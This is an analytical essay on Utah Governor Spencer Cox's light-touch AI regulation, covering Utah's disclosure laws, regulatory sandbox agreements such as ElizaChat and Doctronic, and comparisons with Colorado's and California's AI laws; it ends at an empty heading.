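# Spencer Cox on AI regulation: innovation with light-touch guardrails

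## Cox and the Utah AI laws he offers as a model

Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, argues that a state can promote artificial intelligence and still protect its residents if it regulates how people use AI but not how it is built. He offers Utah's own laws as the model. As governor he can sign or veto bills, but the AI bills came from legislators, chiefly Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss. On October 6, 2026, according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026), Cox signed an order on how state agencies adopt AI, which calls for staff training and for human review of decisions that affect individual rights. In *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cox and Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's Department of Commerce, urged federal agencies and other states to consider the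 Utah model.

AI development means building and training a model, as companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do. AI use means putting a model into a product or service that reaches people, so a Salt Lake City clinic that adds a chatbot to its website is using AI no matter who trained the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. If Congress passed a national AI statute with a broad preemption clause, many of the Utah laws described here could lose their force.

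### The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act

Cox signed the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (Senate Bill 149, or SB 149) in March 2024, and the office it created opened that summer, as StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab* reported. The Act's text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), set two disclosure duties for generative AI, meaning systems that interact with people and produce unscripted, human-like output. A business whose chatbot dealt with a customer had to disclose that the chatbot was AI if the customer asked. A person in a licensed occupation, such as nursing or medicine, had to disclose it prominently without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or by message before a written exchange. The Act also did not permit anyone to provide a licensed service through generative AI without meeting the occupation's requirements.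 Most of the companies that later asked the state for relief faced licensing rules of this kind.

The Act also bars businesses from defending against a consumer-protection claim by saying that generative AI made the statement, committed the act or helped with it. For example, Utah's consumer law already treats knowingly passing off used goods as new as a deceptive practice, and a dealer whose chatbot tells a buyer that a used laptop is new cannot blame the chatbot. But this does not obviously lower what the state has to prove. For the deceptive practices listed in the consumer law, the seller must have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the Act leaves open how that applies to a falsehood the chatbot made up. A parallel clause in the criminal code covers anyone who commits an offense with the help of generative AI or intentionally prompts it to commit one. Fines for breaking the disclosure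 rules run up to $2,500 per violation, and the Act sets no rules for how companies train models.

A year later the Utah Legislature narrowed the disclosure duties with SB 226, the *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). Under SB 226, a business has to say whether someone is dealing with a person or an AI only in response to a "clear and unambiguous request." Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in a "high-risk" interaction, which covers an AI collecting sensitive data (health, financial or biometric) or giving advice a person could reasonably rely on for a significant decision, such as medical or legal advice. SB 226 also created a safe harbor that bars the state from bringing an enforcement action over disclosure if the AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. The safe harbor does not cover other consumer-law violations,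 and SB 226 kept the ban on blaming the AI.

SB 226 narrowed the 2024 Act's disclosure duties, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded and the bill's text confirms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe SB 226 as having "extended" the Act, which is true only of its expiration date, which moved from May 2025 to July 2027.

The rest of the Act concerns the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a unit of the Department of Commerce. The office runs what the statute calls a learning laboratory. It picks areas of AI policy to study, consults companies and academics, and recommends legislation in an annual report due to the legislature before November 30. It can also sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, often called a sandbox, which temporarily relaxes certain state rules for a company testing AI in return for oversight and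 reporting. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. The company must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that the likely benefit to consumers may outweigh the risk, that it has a plan for monitoring harm, and that the test is no bigger or longer than the risk allows. Every law that the agreement does not expressly adjust still applies, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

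### ElizaChat and the mental health law

The office signed its first agreement on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app schools can offer to teenagers for conversations about relationships, emotions and personal goals. Utah requires a license to provide mental health therapy, and software cannot hold one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, if the app inadvertently strays into a conversation that only a licensed therapist may have, the company gets 30 days to correct the problem. Cox and Busse describe these agreements as "temporary, tailored exemptions," but ElizaChat's agreement mainly gives the company time to fix a mistake and does not permit it to provide therapy.

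In return, ElizaChat accepted conditions listed on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page. The company introduces the app in phases, in participating school districts, with parental consent and limits on topics. The app must assess users for signs of distress and immediately pass high-risk cases to trusted adults. The office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing oversee the test, and the company files regular reports on performance, safety and outcomes. The 2024 Act limited a first agreement to 12 months, with one possible 12-month extension.

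Companies may have their own reasons to like the arrangement. When ElizaChat applied in July 2024, its chief executive said that the more the company showed the state, the better its chance "to shape policy" (TechBuzz News, 2024).

While it negotiated with ElizaChat, the office was also studying AI and mental health more broadly. Cox and Busse write that it consulted hundreds of people and came back with three recommendations: legal protection for developers who follow best practices, guidance for mental health professionals who use AI, and stronger consumer protection, especially limits on selling data and targeting advertisements. These became House Bill 452 (HB 452), which passed unanimously and took effect in May 2025. It applies to chatbots that offer, or that a reasonable person would take to offer, something like therapy, and it puts these requirements on the companies that supply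 them:

- The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, again at the start of a conversation after seven days away, and whenever the person asks.
- The company may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or messages, apart from narrow exceptions such as passing records to a health care provider with the user's consent.
- The chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship.
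- The company may not use what a person types to choose or tailor advertisements for other products.

A company that writes, files and follows a safety policy meeting the law's standards has a defense if the state accuses it of practicing therapy without a license. The study recommended this protection for developers.

Cox and Busse present HB 452 as evidence that the Utah method works. The bill is a good example of consultation but a weaker example of learning from a test. The legislature passed it within a few months of the ElizaChat agreement, long before the agreement's first term could have ended, so the law must rest mainly on what the office heard from experts and companies, and hardly at all on how teenagers fared with the app.

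### Doctronic and the later agreements

The office has signed at least seven agreements, all in health care. National Law Review lists the first three. The second, with the dental company Dentacor, dates to May, according to Government Technology. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three more in October 2026.

| Company | What the AI does | Date |
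|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Supports teenagers' mental wellness through schools | December 2024 |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose certain dental conditions | May 2025 |
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for chronic conditions | Announced January 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric prescriptions | Spring 2026 |
| August AI | Renews prescriptions | October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes topical treatment | October 2026 |
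| Expect Fitness | Provides care plans for pelvic floor therapy | October 2026 |

Doctronic's agreement drew national attention. The company's system questions a patient who wants to renew an existing prescription, checks for side effects and drug interactions, and recommends for or against a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The state planned the test in phases. In the first, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the physician reviews it soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample. The program went live in December 2025, according to Deseret News (2026). The office lists the agreement's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and must approve any continuation.

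The fullest public account of what the state has learned is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written when the tool had been live for about three months. By then the office had received two monthly reports. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and where the AI and a physician disagreed, Doctronic's analysis put the risk at "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team that tried to break the system found potential weaknesses, though the office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office said it did "not yet have robust evidence" of benefits. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office later prepared for the state's medical board, adds, without giving figures, that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed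 with one another and that the system tended to be overcautious.

This evidence is weak, and for now the claim that the agreements improve people's lives rests on anecdotes. A physician was approving every renewal, so the clean record reflects the work of the AI and the physician together and is little guide to how the AI would do in phase three. These documents also have no data on whether patients got their medicine sooner or stayed healthier, and the ElizaChat page has no outcome data at all.

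The sharpest criticism came from inside the state government. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live, and it asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a new clinical judgment about dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without that judgment, it said, can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

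The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. It offered to share data with the board and invited comments on future proposals. It also said that such a letter should have resulted from a public meeting.

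The reply is a fair answer about phase one, but a weaker one to the board's underlying worry, since the pilot is meant to find out whether the physician can be less involved. The department did not dispute what the board said about consultation. The meeting the department cited, where the office's director explained the safeguards to the board, took place in March, months after launch.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed the call for suspension in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in JAMA Health Forum. The analysis credited the state with meaningful guardrails but found little evidence from before the launch and unresolved questions about who is accountable.

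The office did change the program. It removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list and tightened the test for leaving phase one from 250 prescriptions overall to 250 within each group of medications. The board now has a working group that meets with the office about proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new ones. But the state also went further in the direction that worried the board by allowing Nolla Health's system to recommend first prescriptions. The earlier pilots could only handle renewals. Two physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions at the start, and the company can apply for lighter review once the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time, with no missed safety stops. Legion Health has to pass 98% for renewals alone. The threshold is therefore lower for the riskier task, though diagnosis may leave more room for reasonable disagreement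 than renewal does.

### The 2026 session

In 2026 the Utah Legislature changed the office's rules with HB 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments*. The bill requires regular audits of every company with an agreement and allows two 12-month extensions, up from one in the 2024 Act, so a test can now last three years. It also lets the office and another agency sign a "joint interpretation agreement," which clarifies how an existing rule applies to an AI product without relaxing it. The learning laboratory's stated purpose changed from encouraging the "development" of AI in Utah to encouraging "responsible deployment," a small edit that fits Cox's distinction between development and use.

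The office lists two other new laws among the legislation it supported. HB 276 gives people a way to act against someone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without consent. It also requires provenance data, a digital record that shows whether a picture came from a camera or an AI generator. HB 408, which is mainly about social media, sets a standard that lets users take their data to a competing service.

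Bills that would have put heavier duties on AI companies failed. HB 438, which would have penalized companies whose chatbots have harmful conversations with minors, failed against overwhelming industry opposition, according to KSL's *Rep. Kennedy*. HB 286, which would have required safety plans from AI developers, died after the White House objected.

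## Cox's argument for regulating uses and leaving development alone

Utah's approach to AI is known as "light-touch" regulation, meaning that the state places few binding duties on companies, aims them at specific harms, and adds rules as evidence comes in. The phrase goes back at least to February 20, 2024, when Senator Cullimore told a House committee considering the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act that "government should have a light touch," according to IAPP's *Utah brings gen AI into consumer protection realm with bill passage*. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* later applied the label to the state's whole strategy, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* describes a model that keeps "regulatory burdens light." Lawyers at the Utah firm Kirton McConkie, writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), accept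 the label only in part because they think it can understate how much Utah regulates AI at the point where a person deals with it.

Cox does not use the phrase "light-touch" in his main statements on AI. He came closest at Utah's 2024 AI summit, where he spoke of avoiding a "heavy hand of government stifling innovation," as TechBuzz reported. He also argued in the speech that legislatures are too slow for AI. Utah's legislature meets for about 45 days a year, and the technology changes daily. He therefore wanted regulators to work with companies to help them "do things right," instead of waiting to catch them doing something wrong.

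### The arms race and ordinary consumer protection

Cox gave the fullest statement of his view in June 2025, when a reporter asked about a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. He said on PBS Utah's *Governor's Monthly News Conference* (2025) that the United States is in a "global arms race" to develop AI. If every state told developers how to build their models, he argued, the result would be a "hodgepodge" of rules and the country would lose the race. Utah had therefore been careful "to not tell these models what to do or how to do their business." But the state can step in when a company uses AI in a commercial product that affects Utah residents, which Cox called "normal consumer protection as we would do with anything else."

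The arms-race premise does not fully support Cox's conclusion. It is a reason to worry about fifty different sets of rules for developers, but a single national set would not create a hodgepodge. It also does not show how much any particular rule would slow a developer down. Requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities might delay them by a few weeks, and Cox has not argued that such a delay would decide the race.

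In their article published the same month, Cox and Busse argue for restraint on more general grounds, without mentioning China. They worry that premature or overly broad rules can stifle a promising technology before anyone sees its benefits. "Our aim in Utah isn't to regulate AI more," they write. "It's to regulate it better." In practice, the state's AI office looks for policies that address the effects of AI and avoids mandates on how companies create it.

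### The lesson of social media

Cox and Busse also warn against waiting too long. They blame slow and fragmented policymaking for social media's invasive data collection and for algorithms that they say contributed to mental health problems among young people.

Cox is much harsher when he speaks. In *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI*, a November 2025 NPR interview, Inskeep asked him about the downsides of the AI boom. Cox repeated that the country had to build, because otherwise China and Russia would. But he wanted to be "incredibly cautious" about deploying AI where it affects children, families and schools. He said social media companies had used their technology to "utterly destroy" children's mental health, and that AI would be even worse.

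A few weeks later, at the state's AI summit on December 2, he told technology executives that "you do not hate these companies enough." KSL's *Humankind reckoning* (2025) reported that Cox had once toured college campuses as a "true tech optimist," telling students that social media would bring the world together. He now accused the companies of knowingly causing eating disorders, pornography addiction and suicides. McKellar's *Cox talks data center* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he said he would "jettison every social media company into the sun" if he could.

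Cox's argument holds even if these accusations are too strong, as long as earlier rules would have prevented some of the harm, which is plausible but hard to test. Utah's experience suggests that courts can be an obstacle as well as slowness. The state passed laws in 2023 and 2024 requiring safety features for minors on social media, but courts paused them over constitutional concerns, Deseret News reported in March 2025. If similar objections apply to limits on what a chatbot may say, acting early will not be enough. Cox has said that the Supreme Court would back him on sexualized chatbots for children.

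The two warnings in the June article are also in some tension, since a state that fears acting both too early and too late needs a way to tell when to act. Cox's answer is for regulators to learn alongside companies. That is reasonable for harms that show up quickly in a small test, but social media's effects on teenagers took years to become visible, and a 12-month pilot could easily miss something similar.

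### The pro-human initiative

At the December 2025 summit, Cox also launched what he calls the pro-human AI initiative. Its first principle is that AI should be human-guided, so that people control it, can understand it and can hold someone accountable for it. The second is that AI should be human-enhancing, expanding what people can do without replacing or diminishing them. Cox told the summit that every decision about AI should start with whether it serves humankind or is "making us dumber and worse," according to Deseret News.

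The initiative has six parts, which the state calls pillars. Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative* lists them, and Cox's speech supplied many of the details:

- **Public protection:** relief from regulation for companies testing AI, with "essential guardrails" such as transparency about bots and deepfakes. Cox's usual word for legal limits on harmful uses of AI is guardrails.
- **Workforce:** $10 million for a training program that covers AI, energy and "deep tech" fields such as semiconductors and quantum computing.
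- **Industry:** economic incentives tied to pro-human values, and an award for the best pro-human AI companies.
- **Academic research:** a consortium that sets "moonshot challenges" and connects researchers with startups.
- **Learning:** work with schools and universities to use AI in teaching while keeping people central to the classroom.
- **State government:** AI tools for state employees, with privacy safeguards.

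The initiative is mostly spending, prizes and coordination, and it puts no new legal duties on companies. Even the public protection pillar starts with regulatory relief. Cox left binding rules to the 2026 legislature, where he expected bills on AI companions and deepfakes, but the main bill on companions failed.

The workforce money is also small compared with the change Cox expects. He told NPR that plumbers would do well because of AI and attorneys would do "very poorly," and that he did not know what such a disruption would mean.

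In February 2026 the state named a nine-member task force to run the initiative. Busse and Jefferson Moss, who by then led the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, co-chair it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026) lists the other members as Cullimore, three state officials who run education or government operations, a university president, a machine learning professor and the co-founder of an AI company. None comes from an outside consumer group, a noticeable gap for a body whose tasks include protecting the public.

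The executive order of October 6, 2026 applies the two principles to the state itself. Besides the staff training and human review described earlier, it makes the Department of Government Operations responsible for technical safeguards against cyberattacks and "rogue AI agents," and for a system of digital identity that people can verify cryptographically. KSL reported that agencies must also be open about AI's role in a decision. The order is the initiative's most concrete product so far, though it binds only state agencies.

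The next summit is on December 8, 2026, when the state plans to announce the first three winners of the company award. Utah Policy's *Pro-Human AI Summit is Dec. 8* (2026) lists Cox as a keynote speaker, alongside senior figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Data centers and competition

Cox's support for data centers has grown. In his 2024 speech he said that one proposed project would use 1.4 gigawatts, about a third of the power Utah uses, and that "the math does not work" unless the state produces much more energy. In June 2025 he called himself "fairly agnostic." He said data centers bring investment but few jobs, and that companies would build them somewhere and draw on the regional power supply anyway, so Utah might as well have them.

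At a Politico event in Washington in February 2026, Cox said states should support data centers without "handing out favors." The companies could pay for the buildings themselves, he said, because they "have more money than any companies in the history of the world," according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI*. A 2025 Utah law, SB 132, aims to keep the cost of data centers' electricity off other customers' bills.

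A much larger project tested this position in April 2026, when a state development board approved plans for a data center campus in rural Box Elder County that could eventually use nine gigawatts, about twice what the whole state consumes. Cox said the country had "an obligation" to build such projects and compared the competition to the nuclear arms race. According to KPCW's *Cox* (2026), he dismissed complaints that the board had rushed, saying, "We think that taking time makes things better or safer – it absolutely does not."

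Within two weeks he had changed his tone. After large protests he said that "people are right to push back" and that the process "wasn't great," and the developer agreed to seek approval only for a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts, as KSL's *Beyond data centers* (2026) reported. On May 29 he signed an order telling agencies to protect water, air quality and electricity customers and to give the public a meaningful chance to comment (Utah Governor's Office, *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah*, 2026). The order has no detailed plan for meeting those goals, as E&E News' *Utah governor outlines data center policy framework* noted. In August he called for reform of the board, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was 'not good,' Gov. Cox says* (2026), and said in PBS Utah's *Governor's Monthly News Conference* (2026) that he would support a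 law allowing only closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water.

Cox also wants more competition. "We need thousands of AI companies in this country," he said at the December 2025 summit, and he did not want to "end up with five" (Cabrera, 2025, *'States must act'*). Utah has tried to help by requiring some technology companies to let users take their data elsewhere. That may make it easier to start a company that builds products on someone else's model. It does much less to reduce the cost of training a frontier model, which is a large part of why so few companies make them. A state that leaves development alone has few ways to change that.

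### When a chatbot rule changes the design

At the Politico event, Cox distinguished between developing a model to compete with China and how AI is used. He said he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state."

However, a rule about chatbots can affect how companies build them. To comply with HB 438, the failed 2026 bill, companies would have had to change what their companion chatbots do. People talk to these chatbots as they would to a friend or partner. According to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, the bill would have required an hourly reminder to minors that they were not talking to a human, and banned content that promotes suicide, self-harm, illegal activity or sexual behavior to minors.

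The best reply is that a chatbot product is separate from the model it runs on. A late version of the bill before the Utah Legislature put its duties on the "operators" of companion chatbots, regardless of who had trained the underlying model. Without retraining the model, an operator could meet the hourly rule with a timer and the content ban with a filter that checks each answer before a child sees it.

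Regulating uses separately from development works well for reminders and disclosures but less well for content bans. Filters miss some banned content, and a company that makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does, may find it more reliable to train the unwanted behavior out. So the distinction fairly describes what Utah orders companies to do, but the law may still influence how they develop their models.

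One of Cox's principles is harder to satisfy by regulating only uses. He wants AI to be "understandable in how it functions," but even the companies that train today's models can only partly explain how those models work internally. An honest label on a chatbot would not fix that. If Utah legally required the models themselves to meet this principle, it would have to regulate development.

A more serious problem is that some models are dangerous before anyone puts them in a consumer product. In May 2026 Cox pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that banks, power grids and governments depend on. If China had built it first, he said, "it's over." He was arguing for winning the race with China, but the danger is also a reason to care how American companies test and secure such models, and consumer protection law does little about either.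 By September he was asking Congress for guardrails on the development of advanced models, as KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reported.

### Innovation, safety and the "hodgepodge"

Cox often says there is no need to choose between innovation and safety. In a December 2025 National Review article quoted in Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human*, he, Busse and Moss went further: "Guardrails do not slow innovation. Done right, they can accelerate it." This is hard to reconcile with his warning that a hodgepodge of state rules on development would lose the race. If those rules would slow companies down, at least some safety rules do slow innovation.

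Cox can answer that he and Busse claimed only that "with the right structure, we can have both," and that the right structure leaves development alone. But fifty states can also write conflicting rules about uses, and a chatbot company would have to follow all of them. The Kirton McConkie lawyers offer a partial solution. A company that tells users throughout a conversation that they are talking to AI qualifies for Utah's safe harbor and is better placed to satisfy disclosure rules elsewhere. One strict disclosure practice can satisfy many laws, but it would not help if, for example, two states required different ways of checking a child's age.

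The evidence that guardrails speed up innovation is thin. The initiative's website cites the growth of Utah's technology industry, which was more than 10% over five years, around 2.5 times the national rate. Much of that growth came before the state's first AI law took effect in 2024, and Utah's rules are too few to be a good test of what heavier ones would do.

The Box Elder project is a clearer case, and it goes against the slogan. Cox first defended the speed of the approval, then accepted a smaller first phase and more scrutiny because residents worried about water, air and power. He may well have struck a sensible balance, but he gave up some speed to do so.

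### What industry support shows

At the June 2025 news conference, Cox cited the companies' approval as evidence for his approach: "AI companies actually support what we are doing." A skeptic would say that companies naturally like weak rules. Utah narrowed its 2024 disclosure law the following year through two separate bills, according to *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025). HB 438, which failed against the industry opposition described earlier, is stronger evidence for the skeptic. It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

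Cox can reasonably reply that he signs bills that powerful companies dislike. In March 2025 he signed a law on app stores and parental consent over the objections of Apple and Google. Signing it shows he is willing to oppose large technology companies, but it is only indirect evidence about his AI policy because the law regulates app stores.

HB 452, the law on mental health chatbots, is a better example for Cox. Developers supported it even though it bans the sale of users' health information, which restricts how they can make money. They also got a legal defense in return. Consumer advocates backed the bill too, and their support is better evidence of good design because, unlike the companies, they had no interest in keeping the rules weak.

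## How the Utah approach differs from Colorado's and California's

Cox seems never to have criticized Colorado's or California's AI laws by name. In June 2025 he said he hoped Congress would leave room for Utah's "smart type of regulation" and block a "bad kind of regulation" that would hold AI back, according to KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*. He did not say which laws he meant. Senator Cullimore told Deseret News that the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws was meant to stop "foundational regulations," which restrict the kind of technology companies can develop, and that Utah's laws do not do this.

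The law firm Cooley wrote in *Utah, Colorado Pave Way for AI-Specific State Laws* that Utah's 2024 law focuses on disclosure, while Colorado's puts a wider range of duties on the companies that build and use AI. Reed Smith, in *Colorado’s hesitation in pioneering A.I. regulation mirrors similar hesitation*, called Utah's approach piecemeal and said none of the state's laws came close to Colorado's in scope. Gross (2025), in *California v Colorado*, contrasted Colorado's single comprehensive law with California's incremental approach. All three describe a Colorado law that the state replaced in May 2026 with one closer to Utah's.

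### What Colorado passed in 2024

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, on May 17, 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or are a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan, an apartment, insurance or medical care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and "deployers," the businesses that use the systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The duty applied whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

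Since "reasonable care" is vague, the act listed steps that would create a presumption in a company's favor. A developer had to give deployers documentation, publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of learning of any discrimination. A deployer needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, a written review of what a system does and whom it might harm. HR Dive reported that employers would have to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of modifying the system. Deployers also had to tell people when a system would help decide something about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

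Polis signed the act reluctantly. The Colorado Sun (2024) quoted his letter to legislators, in which he worried about the act's effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" and about a patchwork of state rules. Argento and Gordon report in *Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block* that he also complained of a "complex compliance regime." He still signed because the act would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

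### The replacement

That took most of the two years. A 2025 bill would have exempted small businesses and narrowed the definition of discrimination, but it failed. At a special session in August 2025, legislators only postponed the act to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, a working group convened by Polis agreed unanimously on a new framework, according to StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework*.

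Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted systems designed to increase diversity. xAI and the department also challenged the act on free speech grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that a magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27 until the court could rule.

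The legislature then replaced the act in less than two weeks. The new bill, SB 26-189, passed its final votes 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new duties start on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act's central requirements never applied.

Colorado's 2026 law drops the 2024 act's duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk management programs. It keeps the requirements for documentation, notice, correction of data and human review. The 2024 act made companies try to prevent bad outcomes, while the new law mostly makes them disclose and explain. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from the technology to its outcomes, which seems to me backwards as a description of the legal duties.

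The new law is still broad. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global that it probably covers many of the same business uses as the old one.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1 and held a hearing on a draft on October 26. Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The xAI lawsuit was still going in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

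### California's separate laws

California has passed many narrower AI laws. Its most contested proposal was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

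Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September. Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that Newsom had already warned that over-regulating could put a state in a "perilous" position. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill used a model's size and cost to measure danger, when a smaller model used for critical decisions could be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur." He asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

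Newsom signed a bill along those lines, SB 53, in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. Both took effect in January 2026. Mills reports that California also enacted SB 813 in 2026. As first drafted, that bill would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models as safe and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

### Example: software that screens job applicants

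Suppose a large retailer buys software that scores résumés. Five hundred people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20. The retailer rejects an applicant whom the software ranked 312th.

| State | Duties of the software's maker | Duties of the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Document intended uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions for human review; tell the retailer about major updates; keep records for three years | Notify applicants before using the software; explain its role within 30 days of a rejection; let applicants correct wrong data; offer human review where commercially reasonable; keep records for three years |
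| California (privacy rules from January 2027) | Possible liability under discrimination law if it acts as the retailer's agent | Notify applicants before using the software; explain on request how it reached its result; offer an opt-out or a human appeal, unless an exemption applies |

Utah's disclosure rules do not help this applicant, because they apply to generative AI that talks to customers and to licensed professionals who use it with clients. Employment discrimination law still applies in all three states, and the retailer cannot avoid it by blaming the software. But the applicant may never learn that software ranked her, so she has little reason to suspect discrimination.

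Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers the software because its ranking affected the outcome. It would cover it even if the recruiter had read all 500 résumés, as long as the ranking was more than a trivial factor. If the applicant sues for discrimination, the court divides fault between the two companies. The maker is liable only if the retailer used the software as intended, and neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The right to human review may be weak here, since the retailer could argue that reviewing 480 rejections is not commercially reasonable.

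California's privacy rules apply only when software "substantially replaces" a human decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They probably apply here, because nobody looked at the applicant's résumé. They would not apply if a recruiter who understood the scores and had the authority to overrule the software had reviewed every application. Even if the rules apply, the retailer does not have to offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software does so without unlawful discrimination. California's rules mostly exempt small companies, whereas Colorado's cover businesses of every size.

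In Utah, Cox's October 2026 order on human review would not help the applicant, because it covers only state agencies.

### Example: a company that trains a frontier model

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in SB 53. Neither Utah nor Colorado puts duties on the company during training. If the company then releases the model as a general chatbot, Colorado's decision-making law does not apply as long as nobody markets the chatbot for consequential decisions and the company's terms forbid using it for them.

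In California, the company has to do the following under SB 53:

- **Safety framework:** publish, and then follow, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The plan must also cover how the company protects the model from theft.
- **Release reports:** publish a summary of its risk assessments before it releases a new frontier model, including what part outside evaluators played.
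- **Incident reports:** tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Whistleblowers:** give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. These duties apply only to the developer, not to businesses that merely use the model.

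SB 53 regulates development, which Cox said states should leave alone, but it does little of what he warned about. Companies write their own safety plans, so the law does not tell them how to build their models. Nor does it ban any kind of technology, as Cullimore complained foundational regulations do. It is closer in spirit to Utah's disclosure rules than to SB 1047. At least one Utah legislator liked the idea. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that HB 286, the failed Utah bill on safety plans, echoed California's law.

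Utah also benefits from California's SB 53 without having to pass a similar law. Companies train one model for the whole country, and anyone in Utah can read the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish. This makes it easier for Utah to leave AI development unregulated.

### Chatbots and children

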